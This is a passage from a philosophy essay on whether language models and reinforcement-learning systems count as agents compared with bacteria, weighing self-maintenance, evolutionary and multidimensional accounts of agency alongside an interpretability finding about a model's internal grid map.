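Some of the model's other mistakes were reasonable given how it seemed to represent the grid. The researchers decoded a map of the grid from the model's internal activity and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. This evidence is only suggestive, because changing the activity in a single layer did not reliably change the model's moves.

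### Goals that come from outside

Some biologists accept that machines behave as if they had goals but deny that these goals belong to the machines. Johannes Jaeger argues that an AI system is not a true agent because it does not produce and maintain itself, and because people set its goals. Horibe and Suzuki make a similar argument about a loop in which a system compresses its many small-scale states into a few large-scale variables, which then constrain the small parts. They accept that large language models have both halves of this loop but deny that the models are agents, because engineers shape the loop to fit an external objective, such as predicting text or pleasing human raters. In their view, a bacterium has minimal agency because its loop serves to maintain its own metabolism.

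The origin of a goal is a weak basis for this distinction, because bacteria did not choose their goals either. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* argues that an organism whose behaviour was shaped by natural selection is no more the cause of that behaviour than a robot lawnmower is of its own. Horibe and Suzuki could reply that selection, unlike an engineer, has no objective. But their evidence that organisms reorganise themselves includes the bacteria that evolved a weaker response to warmth, and a line of fruit flies whose visual system regressed over 1,400 generations in the dark. In both cases a population changed over generations, so the fair comparison is with a network that engineers keep retraining, not with a single frozen copy.

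An engineered cell would test whether a system's origin matters to its agency. If a laboratory assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule from a written specification, and it then fed, repaired itself and divided like any other, it would be odd to deny it a kind of agency that its natural twin has just because people specified its organisation. Horibe and Suzuki themselves suggest that artificial agents might become possible if machines had to maintain their internal organisation to persist. That suggestion makes self-maintenance the deciding condition, regardless of whether the system was designed.

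*The Deliberation Model* locates agency in situations where selection has not settled what to do. A gazelle that is grazing when a lion approaches has to weigh food against safety, and it may have no inherited instruction for that exact situation. Bacteria sometimes pause when signals conflict, but it is an open question whether selection has also settled how they resolve the conflict. The paper excludes machines that follow rules fixed in advance. But a language model may also face a combination of demands that was absent from its training and for which nobody wrote a rule. If the gazelle is an agent because its situation is new, the paper needs another reason to exclude the model.

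Philosophers who focus on learning and action are more willing to count machines as agents. Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead may act for reasons. Leonard Dung treats agency as having several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy, planning and the ability to affect the world directly. On his approach, a bacterium can rank higher on some dimensions and a language model on others, so neither has to be more of an agent overall.

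This fits the evidence better than a single verdict does. A language model can plan a rhyme or adjust to a written change in the rules, which no bacterium can do. A bacterium rebuilds the machinery it uses to steer, while a model's weights remain stored whether it succeeds or fails. Self-maintenance accounts identify a real difference here, which may well affect whether anything can be good or bad for the system itself. They are mistaken only if they treat this difference as proof that a machine's behaviour cannot depend on its expected results. An experimenter can test for that dependence by changing those results and seeing whether the behaviour changes.
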